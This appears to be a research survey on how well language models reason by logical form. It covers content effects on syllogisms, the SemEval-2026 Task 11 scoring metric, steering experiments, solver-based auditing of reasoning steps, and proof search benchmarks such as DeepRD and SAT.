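In early 2026, research teams competed in SemEval-2026 Task 11 to build systems that judge syllogisms by form. One subtask used plain English arguments, another added irrelevant premises, and two more repeated these tests in twelve languages. The ranking score was

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

with both accuracy and CE in percentage points. This CE differs from the one that Bertolazzi and colleagues used. It averages the size of the gaps between plausible and implausible arguments with the size of the gaps between valid and invalid ones. A system that leans towards answering "invalid" therefore gets a high content effect even if it ignores content.

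*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested several systems, including one in which a language model translated each argument into logic and a solver, Z3, decided whether it was valid. This system's accuracy was 50.5% on valid plausible arguments and 53.9% on valid implausible ones, against 98.0% and 97.2% on the corresponding invalid ones. Plausibility hardly affected accuracy, yet the competition's formula gave a content effect of about 26 points. The formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues gives about −0.02. Accuracy was low on valid arguments because the translations contained errors, which usually broke the link between a valid argument's premises and its conclusion.

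A single mistake can also lower the score sharply. On the plain English test of 191 questions, one wrong answer lowered it from 100 to about 58. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) compared the real entries with simulated systems whose errors were unrelated to content. Only four entries had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

At least nine teams got a perfect score on the plain English subtask, and not all of them used a symbolic component. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters in place of the nouns. A program then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score with a table of valid forms.

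By contrast, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small transformer to classify arguments directly, without a solver or written steps. For the plain English subtask, they used about 23,500 examples. A program had generated most of these from the 256 possible forms of syllogism, some with nonsense words. Their networks got perfect scores on three subtasks, but accuracy fell to 89% on the one that combined irrelevant premises with twelve languages. Syllogisms have a fixed, small size, so the limits on what a transformer can compute without steps don't prevent it from classifying them. A network can learn to ignore content across these forms, but that doesn't guarantee it will succeed on longer arguments.

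Gemini 3 Flash, which is newer than the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, judged 98.4% of the plain English arguments correctly by itself. Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of its errors to plausibility. Their example is "No bikes are cars. Every bike is a vehicle. So some vehicles are bikes". The model called this valid, but the official label is "invalid". The model's answer was logically correct, because the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if any bikes exist, and the organisers had confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that the task assumes they do. Kartáč and colleagues found the same problem in a question about birds and animals, and explain that such an argument lacks the standard layout of a syllogism.

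The lookup program made the opposite error on a French argument in which "dog" and "canine" were both translated as "chien". The argument was still valid, since giving two words the same replacement can't make a valid argument invalid. The program rejected it because it found only two terms instead of the required three.

Logical notation does not by itself make a language model reason formally. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, to translate arguments into formulas, and a theorem prover to judge them. This combination was 95.8% accurate on their validation questions. When the language model judged the formulas itself, its accuracy was 79.2%, lower than the 84.2% it achieved on the original English. The formulas still contained words, as in "electronicdevice(x)", and the meanings of those words could still influence the model.

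Step-by-step reasoning did not always help. Akinfaderin and Diallo gave Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved examples in the prompt. When they added step-by-step reasoning to the examples, the model's content effect rose from 3.8 to 10.1 points on the competition's measure. This is weak evidence that the steps made the bias worse, because the test had only 200 questions. On a test of that size, an unbiased system with 85% accuracy would have an expected content effect of about 5.7 points, according to a formula that Kartáč and colleagues derived.

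### Obligation, permission and knowledge

Content also affects reasoning in other logics. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five models on arguments about what is obligatory or permitted, such as the valid inference from "A is obligatory" to "A is permitted", and on arguments about what is certain or possible. On one-premise arguments about obligation and permission, GPT-4o's direct answers were 94.0% accurate when the content agreed with common sense, 87.3% when it consisted of nonsense words, and 72.3% when it contradicted common sense. Microsoft's Phi-4 showed the reverse pattern, doing best when the content contradicted common sense.

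Writing out steps improved accuracy less reliably here than on the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues. On one-premise arguments about obligation, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 84.2% to 85.3% and lowered Phi-4's from 82.5% to 78.6%. On two-premise arguments about obligation, it raised GPT-4o's from 78.3% to 85.9%. All five models tested date from 2024.

Some of the errors are open to dispute. Given "You must take care of your health", GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows. Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error because they treat "can choose to" as expressing permission. But in ordinary English it suggests that the person may also choose not to, which contradicts the premise. Judging whether an inference follows form requires first deciding which logical form each sentence has, and English often leaves room for disagreement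 about that.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias in the vectors that a model computes. They took the vector at the last token before the answer and averaged it over the arguments that the model called valid, then over those it called invalid. The difference between the averages gives a "validity direction":

v(validity) = mean(called valid) − mean(called invalid)

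They obtained a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true or false. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. As a control, they compared the validity direction with directions for two other yes-or-no distinctions, whether a request was harmful and whether one noun was more general than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility wasn't simply due to both tasks having two possible answers.

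A similarity between vectors could be a coincidence with no effect on the answers. To test this, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a technique called steering, adding the plausibility vector to the model's internal vectors, or subtracting it, while the model judged validity. In some of the later layers, this reversed most of the model's validity judgments, and steering with the validity vector reversed most of its judgments of whether statements were true. In every model except Qwen3-4B, at least one layer had a reversal rate above 75%. In Qwen3-4B, the rate reached only about 50%.

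Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity between the validity and plausibility directions went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. But written steps reduced the content effect without making the two directions significantly less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the reason open. In their plots of the vectors, arguments the model called valid were further from those it called invalid after written steps, and fewer were near the boundary. One possibility is therefore that plausibility still shifted the vectors in the same direction but changed fewer answers.

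They also reduced the bias without any written steps. They subtracted the average vector for the truth task from the average for the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 with little change in accuracy. They chose the layer by comparing accuracy and content effect across layers, so this result is a best case.

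Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the directions overlap because most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises. A model would then have few examples that separate validity from truth.

### Variable binding

To apply Hop, a system has to treat x as Sam during one inference and as Alex, or anyone else, during another. Psychologists and computer scientists call this variable binding. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes a definition by Marcus and colleagues, in which binding ties a variable to "an arbitrary instantiation of that variable". Binding is connected to formality because the instantiation is arbitrary, so the rule has to work for any value, including names and nouns that the system has never encountered in that role.

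Transformers have no built-in variables, but attention could do a similar job. Each token has two vectors, a key that attention compares with the current position's query and a value that carries the information passed on. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets the key as a role, such as "subject of the premise", and the value as what fills it, such as Sam. The binding is only approximate, because a head that gives Sam a weight of 0.9 and Alex a weight of 0.1 passes on a mixture of both, whereas Hop uses Sam alone. The approximation works best when the keys for different roles are nearly perpendicular and attention concentrates on a few tokens.

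There is experimental evidence that training can produce such mechanisms. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examined a transformer trained on programs that require looking up variables' values. In a simple case, a program sets a to 3 and then b to a, and the model must give the value of b. The model learned to use its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, as a memory with addresses where it could store values and retrieve them later, without a built-in operation for doing so. This shows that a transformer can learn to bind variables, but it doesn't show that language models do so reliably in English.

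*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) looked at which tokens attention heads follow when the order changes. A positional head keeps attending to the same place, such as the previous token, whatever is there. A symbolic head follows a token to its new place. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, while those in later layers tended to be more symbolic. But a head that follows a token may still be using its meaning, since it could follow "Sam" because of what the name means or because of its role in the argument.

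Kim, Valentino and Freitas studied how language models process syllogisms. According to Akinfaderin and Diallo's summary of the findings, a group of attention heads suppresses the middle term, which the two premises share, and passes on the information needed for the conclusion. This resembles a rule that works for any nouns. However, other heads encode beliefs about the world and interfere with the result.

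## Whether each written step is valid

World knowledge can distort an inference, but models also write invalid steps when they have no such knowledge. A step is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where the statements it relies on are true. In the problem about Alex, InstructGPT wrote "Numpuses are jompuses", which did not follow from the premises, and nothing in its training text about numpuses could have caused the error.

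### Right answers, valid chains and sound systems

A right answer does not show that the steps leading to it were valid. For example, a model might reach the right answer by writing "Sam is a zumpus. Every zumpus is slow. So Sam is slow," when the premises about Sam don't mention zumpuses. The first two sentences would then have no support. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question will also be right about half the time, whatever it writes beforehand.

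A chain can also end in a wrong answer when most of its reasoning is sound. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle about the drinks and jobs of Adam, Beth and Chris. The chain's steps correctly established that Adam was the engineer and Chris the teacher, but the final answer swapped their jobs. Scoring only the final answer would give this chain no credit, although only its last line was wrong.

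Even a thousand chains made up entirely of valid steps would not show that a model is sound. Soundness is a claim about every chain that a system could write, and a model that samples its tokens does not have it. The network gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V))

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so every token has some probability. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero, even if the text contains an invalid step. Training can make an invalid step such as "Sam is a zumpus" extremely unlikely, but not impossible.

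In practice, computers round very small probabilities to zero, and many systems drop unlikely tokens before sampling. Neither practice makes a model sound, because both remove tokens for being improbable rather than invalid. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee soundness either, because a false step can be highly probable, as in the problem about Polly. A particular model might never write an invalid step under greedy decoding, but researchers have not proved this of any large language model. They can only measure how often the steps are valid.

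### Parsing steps into logic

Saparov and He made this measurement easier by keeping the language very simple. They used a small grammar to turn logical formulas into the English sentences of each ProntoQA problem, so a program could use the same grammar to turn a model's sentences back into formulas. The program then tested whether each formula was provable from the earlier ones.

The parser turns line 3 of the wumpus derivation, "Sam is a yumpus", into yumpus(Sam). The program can derive this from lines 1 and 2 with a single use of Hop, so the step is valid. It is also atomic, meaning it takes only one application of a rule, and it lies on the expected path to the answer.

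The table shows how the program would classify this step and four others if the problem also contained the premise "Every yumpus is loud". The question is still whether Sam is slow.

| Step | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Sam is a yumpus", after "Sam is a wumpus" | Strictly valid, atomic, correct | One Hop, on the path to "slow" |
| "Sam is slow", straight after "Sam is a wumpus" | Strictly valid, not atomic | Two Hops at once |
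| "Sam is loud", after "Sam is a yumpus" | Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | One Hop, but away from the goal |
| "Every wumpus is slow" | Broadly valid | Needs a rule other than Axiom and Hop |
| "Sam is a zumpus" | Invalid | Nothing in the premises leads to it |

On five-hop problems with invented words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid, and 5.9% were invalid. These shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off. The invalid share may include some harmless steps, since the program counted any sentence it could not parse as incorrect. Smaller models in the GPT-3 family wrote invalid steps more often.

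Saparov and He called a proof correct if some path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion. A correct proof could therefore contain invalid steps off that path, and some of InstructGPT's did, because the model had made a mistake and then returned to the right path. Across 48 experiments, the share of right answers closely followed the share of correct proofs, provided that skipped steps and broadly valid steps counted as acceptable. On these simple problems, right answers were a reasonable guide to whether a model had found a proof, but not to whether every sentence it wrote was valid.

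### Testing steps with a solver

A small grammar can't parse the prose that models write about tax law or physics. For such text, researchers usually have a language model translate each step into logic and then pass the result to a solver, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The test relies on this equivalence:

Γ ⊨ φ exactly when Γ together with ¬φ cannot all be true

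Here Γ contains the premises the step relies on, φ is its conclusion, and ¬φ is the negation of φ. The conclusion follows if no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

For "Sam is a yumpus", the solver receives three formulas:

- wumpus(Sam)
- ∀x (wumpus(x) → yumpus(x))
- ¬yumpus(Sam)

The second formula applies to everything, including Sam, so if Sam is a wumpus, Sam is a yumpus. Combined with the first formula, this gives yumpus(Sam), which contradicts the third. The three can't all be true, so the step passes.

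If the conclusion is "Sam is a zumpus", the third formula becomes ¬zumpus(Sam). All three formulas are true in a situation where Sam is a wumpus and a yumpus but not a zumpus, so the step is invalid. The premises may still allow Sam to be a zumpus. To check, the solver has to run a second test with the conclusion itself in place of its negation.

| Conclusion | Can it be true along with the premises? | Can its negation? | Result |
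|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is a yumpus | Yes | No | Follows |
| Sam is a zumpus | Yes | Yes | Does not follow, but could be true |
| Sam is not a yumpus | No | Yes | Contradicts the premises |
| Anything, from premises that contradict each other | No | No | Follows, but only because everything does |

The solver may also run out of time, and no program can settle all cases in logic with "every" and "some". An audit can therefore give several results other than "follows", and its figures depend on how those results are counted.

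Unlike the ProntoQA program, a solver doesn't need a list of the rules a model might use. It accepts "Every wumpus is slow" without an extra rule, and it accepts a step that makes ten hops at once. It doesn't show whether a step was useful.

Some checkers apply a weaker test. Usmanova and colleagues built one for grid puzzles that rejects a claim only if it contradicts those already accepted. "Sam is a zumpus" would pass such a test, and they acknowledge that an invented claim can pass if it is consistent with the rest.

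### Steps that a solver could not verify

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, audited chains by seven models on eight sets of problems. They instructed each model to write every step in three parts: the statements it used, any background knowledge it assumed, and its conclusion. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated the steps into logic, and the solver Z3 tested them. On ProntoQA, they found the following:

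| Model | Right answers | Unverified steps (average per problem) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 34.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 18.9% |

All seven are small or inexpensive models, and none was among the leading models of December 2026.

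The audit counts a step as unverified if it is invalid, but also if the translation is malformed or the solver can't decide, so the figure for Gemini doesn't measure how many of its steps were invalid. It is unlikely that most of them were, because Mistral 7B got almost a third of the answers wrong, yet its share of unverified steps was less than a third of Gemini's. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its answers without writing any steps, and the audit recorded all of its steps as unverified.

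Hu and colleagues also let the models rewrite steps that scored badly, using feedback from the audit. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in more natural English, this cut Gemini's unverified share from 75.6% to 27.8%, while its correct answers fell from 79.3% to 77.6%. Many of the rejected steps probably hadn't harmed the answer, and Gemini may only have needed to state them more fully. On ProofWriter, which uses simple facts and rules, rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's unverified share from 37.5% to 23.8% and raised its correct answers from 54.3% to 79.9%, so the audit seems to have caught mistakes that led to wrong answers.

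A valid step can also look like a mistake because it is irrelevant. Hu and colleagues used records of the audit to train a version of Qwen2.5-7B to detect its own errors. When asked whether Sally is bitter, the model wrote that Sally is a yumpus and therefore not opaque, marked this as an error and started again. The step was valid, since one premise was "Every yumpus is not opaque", but it was irrelevant to the question, so Saparov and He would class it as misleading.

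Averaged over the eight sets of problems, GPT-5-nano gave the right answer 68.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of its responses had both a right answer and a chain in which every step passed the audit. Because the audit rejects some valid steps, the true share of responses with a right answer and a fully valid chain could be much higher.

### Steps that a solver disproved

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that reached the right answer and 52.4% of the steps in chains that reached a wrong one. They don't name the models that wrote these chains or give the number of chains. For their training data, they used chains by DeepSeek-R1, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplemented with formal checks, but they don't say whether the two percentages come from the same source as this data.

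"Disproved" ought to mean that the premises contradict the step, but the example given beside these figures doesn't fit that meaning. Its premises are that Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A model generated the step "Diana scored higher than Bob", and the formal check identified this as an error. The step is false if Alice scored 4, Bob 3, Diana 2 and Charlie 1, but true if Diana scored 5 instead. Like "Sam is a zumpus", it doesn't follow from the premises but could be true. If the audit counted all such steps as disproved, its figures include steps that the premises neither prove nor contradict.

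The paper is also inconsistent about which solver result counts as a success. One example from economics claims that demand becomes more elastic as the price rises along a straight demand curve. Z3 searches for a counterexample, finds that none is possible and returns "unsat", which proves the claim. But when Cao and colleagues track their model's progress during training, they describe steps with the result "sat" as proven correct, although "sat" means only that the formulas can be true together. Even if "sat" counts as correct, only 17.0% of the steps were correct after 60 rounds of training, up from 14.7% after 20.

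A formal check may also test something other than the claim in the step. In one example, the problem was to find the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The answer is 27, which is 8 + 9 + 10, but the model's reasoning led to 81. Its program used Z3 to check whether 3 × 27³ could equal (3k)³ for some whole number k, which is unrelated to the problem. Z3 found no such k, so the program printed "DISPROVED". The reasoning was wrong, but this formula would have produced the same verdict if the reasoning had been correct.

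Two other results in the paper suggest that the choice of translator matters a great deal. Three models each converted 103 chains into formal checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted 68.9% of them perfectly, Qwen3-235B 63.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 48.5%. In a larger sample of 9,162 chains that had all reached the right answer, the translator predicted the output of each check before running it. Every prediction matched in 59.6% of the chains, and fewer than 1% of the chains had a match rate below 60%. If a translator normally predicts that its checks will succeed, these match rates are hard to reconcile with four steps in ten being disproved, although the two measurements may come from different chains.

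The gap between 39.3% and 52.4% may still reflect a real difference in reasoning, or it could arise because harder problems lead both to more wrong answers and to steps that are harder to translate.

### Why valid steps fail

The audit *Prove What You Can* (November 2026) gives a better idea of the causes because it breaks down rejections by type of inference. The models labelled each step with the rule it used and listed its supporting statements.

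| Kind of step | Share that the prover rejected |
|---|---|
| Introducing "and" | 1.9% |
| Removing "and" | 2.5% |
| Modus ponens | 2.8% |
| From "A or B" and "not A" to "B" | 4.0% |
| Applying an "every" statement to an individual | 11.5% |
| Several inferences in one step | 21.5% |
| Restating something in equivalent words | 28.7% |

The prover accepted nearly all the steps that applied one simple rule. It rejected steps far more often when they depended on what words mean or combined several inferences. It also rejected steps more often on FOLIO (15.0%) than on ProofWriter (5.0%), which has simpler sentences.

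*Prove What You Can* identifies three recurring reasons for rejecting steps. Some steps used knowledge that the premises didn't state. A model might go from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal", which most readers would accept but which doesn't follow by logical form. Other steps left a statement off their list of supports even though the model's explanation used it. This happened in 25.5% of the rejected steps that combined several inferences, compared with 4.2% of the accepted ones. Others were comments about the problem, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's "No information about whether the lion likes the dog is present". That comment may be true, but it is about what the premises contain rather than the lion, so it can't follow from them in the ordinary way.

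Whether a step with an unstated premise is valid depends on which premises we let it assume. Under the strict definition it is invalid, but so are most textbook arguments. An auditor could supply the missing premise, but any step can be made valid this way. For example, the step "Sam is a zumpus" becomes valid if we add "Every yumpus is a zumpus". Hu and colleagues tried to limit this by allowing only background knowledge, such as "a father is a parent", and having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each assumption was acceptable.

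When a mathematical proof fails a formal check, the translation is often at fault. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels proofs using Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step obeys its rules. As a check, Claude Opus 5 read 100 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 labeled "correct", but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled "incorrect". The "correct" labels were therefore much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. The final dataset leaves out every proof whose first failure came from the translation.

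*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar problem in proofs by students. Experts judged 56 of 137 proofs to be fully correct, and the Lean-based system reported an error in 11 of these. The proofs averaged about 8.5 steps, so a false alarm on roughly one valid step in 40 would cause this. Even a low error rate per step can make an audit of whole chains unreliable.

Translation can also hide mistakes. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026) warn in *VeryTrace* that a translator that is given the model's chain may leave out a condition that the chain breaks, which makes a bad step look valid. In their system, a language model writes down the problem's conditions before the translator receives the chain. Combined with repairs to the steps that failed, this raised the number of correct answers on 30 competition problems from 26 to 27, and the score on a planning task from 88.4% to 94.7%. On questions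 about family relationships, it did slightly worse than translating everything at once.

*FaithformBench* (2026) proposes a way to measure both kinds of translation error. It takes steps that people have marked as valid and makes an altered copy of each that is meant to be invalid. A translator turns both versions into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove or refute them. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has probably introduced an error. If the prover proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has probably corrected one.

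With both error rates, we could estimate the true share of invalid steps. Let q be that share, s the fraction of invalid steps that the audit rejects, and f the fraction of valid steps that it rejects by mistake. The audit then rejects

r = q × s + (1 − q) × f

of all steps, so q = (r − f) / (s − f). Suppose that an audit catches 90% of invalid steps and rejects 39.3% of steps overall. If it wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, about 40% of the steps are really invalid. If it wrongly rejects 30%, only about 16% are. The error rates in this example are made up, and Cao and colleagues don't report the real ones for their audit. They do acknowledge that ambiguous descriptions, or ones that rely heavily on common sense, can lead to translation errors and incorrect feedback.

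Researchers can avoid translating proofs by having models write them in a formal language. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models this way. Claude Opus 4.5 made an error on 3.9% of proof lines, Gemini 3.1 on 5.7% and GPT-5.2 on 7.6%, counting syntax errors.

### Models and people as graders

Another way to avoid translation is to have a grader read the original prose. Language models are cheap graders, but they make many mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on steps whose correctness was already known. In the part of the test on logically invalid steps, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each judged 84% of the steps correctly, and GPT-5.4-nano judged 70% correctly. Telling the models the right answer to the problem made no consistent difference,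 so their errors didn't come simply from failing to solve the problem.

For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded the proofs of 11 reasoning models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. *MathArena* (2025) reports that models scored below 25% on the olympiad, even though the best ones often outperformed the top 1% of human participants in the competitions it covers. Models that were good at finding answers could not yet be relied on to write valid proofs.

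*QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs by five newer systems, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did almost perfectly where a standard procedure was available, such as applying a known theorem to an integral. In analysis, which deals with limits and continuous change, their average score was often around 0.88 out of 1, but fewer of their proofs reached the 0.9 needed to pass. These proofs were largely right but had gaps. The grade doesn't measure the share of steps that were valid, because one false step can ruin a long proof and a grader can give credit for a good idea.

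In the same study, the human graders' consensus was 67.7%, while the language models DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick gave 72.2% and 90.2%. According to LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026*, MiniMax M3 scored 36 out of 42 on the 2026 olympiad, but two language models did the grading, using criteria written by human experts. Taking the lower of their two scores makes inflated grades less likely, but part of the improvement over 2025 could still come from the change of graders.

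Mathematicians graded the AI answers to the second batch of problems from First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, and the results came out in June 2026. Nature described the test as the first to combine grading by mathematicians with research-level problems that were not in the models' training data.

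## Whether the model finds a proof when one exists

A model could write only valid steps and still never reach the conclusion, because it also has to find the right ones. A complete set of inference rules guarantees that every conclusion that follows from the premises has a derivation, but not that the model will find it. A search is complete if it always finds a derivation when one exists.

A program can guarantee that it finds a proof when one exists by using a fair search, which never postpones a possible step forever. For example, it can check whether any text of up to ten symbols is a proof of the given sentence, then any text of up to eleven symbols, and so on. Every proof has a finite length, so the program eventually reaches one if it exists.

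If there is no derivation, the search may never end. Forward chaining on the wumpus premises runs out of new facts and stops, which shows that the rules can't produce the sentence. But suppose the premises are "Sam is a person" and "Every person has a parent who is a person". A simple program trying to prove that Sam is slow could add Sam's parent, then that parent's parent, and never run out of people. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can always determine whether a sentence follows from a set of premises in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some".

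Symbolic programs can lack completeness too. Prolog normally tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them. Suppose the first rule is "x is a yumpus if x is a zumpus", the second is "x is a zumpus if x is a yumpus", and the fact that Sam is a yumpus comes last. To show that Sam is a yumpus, Prolog applies the first rule, then the second, then the first again, and never reaches the fact.

### Looking ahead

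Finding a proof involves choosing a step and then carrying it out. Saparov and He found that models usually carried out single steps correctly but often chose badly when several valid steps were available. The following premises offer such a choice:

- Sam is a wumpus.
- Every wumpus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is slow.
- Every wumpus is a zumpus. Every zumpus is a rompus. Every rompus is loud.

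To prove that Sam is slow, we could start with "Sam is a yumpus" or "Sam is a zumpus". Both steps are valid, but only the first leads to the goal, and we can't tell that from the two sentences alone.

Breadth-first search settles the question by following all branches at once, one link per round:

| Round | Reached through yumpus | Reached through zumpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yumpus | zumpus |
| 2 | tumpus | rompus |
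| 3 | slow | loud |

The lookahead of a problem is the number of rounds needed to tell which first step is right. Here it is three. The search can stop before it reaches the goal. If we removed "Every zumpus is a rompus", the second branch would end after round 1. Round 2 would reach only tumpus, so any path to the goal would have to start with yumpus, and the lookahead would be two. With only the first branch, the lookahead would be one, however long the branch was, because there would be no choice to make.

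### DeepRD

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this measure to build DeepRD, a set of 2,220 problems. The branching problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. Each problem comes in two versions. In one, the model is given the links between numbered points and has to find a full path from one point to another. In the other, the links are written as English sentences with invented adjectives, such as "If someone is zdedoa, they are vupon", and the model only has to give the next step of the proof.

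On the hard problems in NLGraph, an older benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. Two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, scored 79% and 75%. These problems require little lookahead, though. Their networks have at least 26 points but so many links that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8.

On DeepRD, every model's accuracy at finding full paths fell abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. For the reasoning models, this happened at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier with more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested the larger o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it found 10% of the paths with two branches and none with more.

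In the English version, the reasoning models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Their accuracy then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the rates expected from random guessing. The models rarely reached their output limit, and their chains of reasoning tended to get shorter on the problems with the largest lookaheads.

Poor choices can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on long chains with no branches. They handled longer chains than they did with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped sharply at large depths. When the prompt listed the links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect. The difficulty on unbranched chains was therefore finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

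R1's written reasoning shows how such an error can end a search. In 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported no path, it had overlooked a link partway along the path in 15 and a branch at the start in 5. In one case it found a single link from point 220 and wrote, "That's the only one with 220 as the start." It then followed that wrong branch to its end without further error. In 20 cases where R1 gave a wrong path, the most common error was an invented link, which appeared in 16.

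Most real problems may be easier than this. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between points in several large networks, including one of facts from Wikidata, where a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. Mathematical proofs are closer to the lookaheads of about 16 to 32 at which next-step accuracy collapsed. In the NaturalProofs collection, the median proof has about 16 lines and a quarter have 32 or more. This comparison is loose because it uses the number of lines in place of lookahead, and someone writing a 32-line proof doesn't necessarily have to look 32 lines ahead to choose the first one.

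### Satisfiability

A satisfiability problem is to decide whether some combination of truth values makes a formula true. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and every clause must be true. A single combination that makes every clause true proves that the formula is satisfiable. To show that a formula with n variables is unsatisfiable, a search has to rule out all 2ⁿ combinations. A conclusion follows exactly when the premises and the conclusion's negation can't all be true, so a model that fails to recognise unsatisfiable formulas fails to find proofs that exist.

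Random 3-SAT problems are hardest for solvers at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Below this threshold almost all formulas are satisfiable, and above it almost none are. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) asked models to find a solution or report that there was none, for formulas with up to ten variables. Near the threshold, the accuracy of GPT-4o and other models without reasoning training fell to about 10%. R1 was more accurate near the threshold than those models were on the easy formulas.

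R1's chains also looked more like a solver's work. It set a variable, worked out the consequences, and returned to an earlier choice after a contradiction, while GPT-4o never revisited a choice. But R1 often stopped with branches unexplored. On one satisfiable formula with ten variables, it wrote, "It seems that every path I try leads to a contradiction", and wrongly concluded that there was no solution. A program could have checked all 1,024 combinations almost instantly. R1's search was less orderly when the same kind of problem was about people's food preferences, so the wording affected its search as well as its judgments of single inferences.

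Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that most of the 12 models they tested leaned heavily towards answering "satisfiable". Such a model can look accurate on a test where most formulas are satisfiable. They therefore made pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differed by one small edit, such as removing a "not". A model got credit only if it was right about both. Always answering "satisfiable" would score zero, and flipping a coin for each formula would score 25% on average.

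GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but the second figure is rough because only about a fifth of its runs with 50 variables finished. Models without reasoning training mostly scored below 20% from 25 variables on. GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, where each clause has two terms, and remained strong at 50 variables. 2-SAT can be solved by fast methods that don't have to try many combinations, but no known method is fast on every 3-SAT problem.

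*MathConstraint* tested newer models on a wider range of problems, such as building a network with certain properties or placing chess queens so that none attacks another. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, asked models either to give a solution or to report that none exists. These were some of the results on 329 problems without tools:

| Model | Fully correct | Right about whether a solution exists |
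|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 72.0% |
| Always answering "no solution" | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The two columns differ because models often said that a solution existed and then gave one that broke the rules. Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, did this more than any other model in the table. Other models failed to find a solution and concluded that there was none. If there was none, they got full marks, because the test doesn't require a proof. Models may therefore get credit for searches they didn't complete.

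The test is also harder than a random sample would be, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of 266 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6%. These models were current in May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

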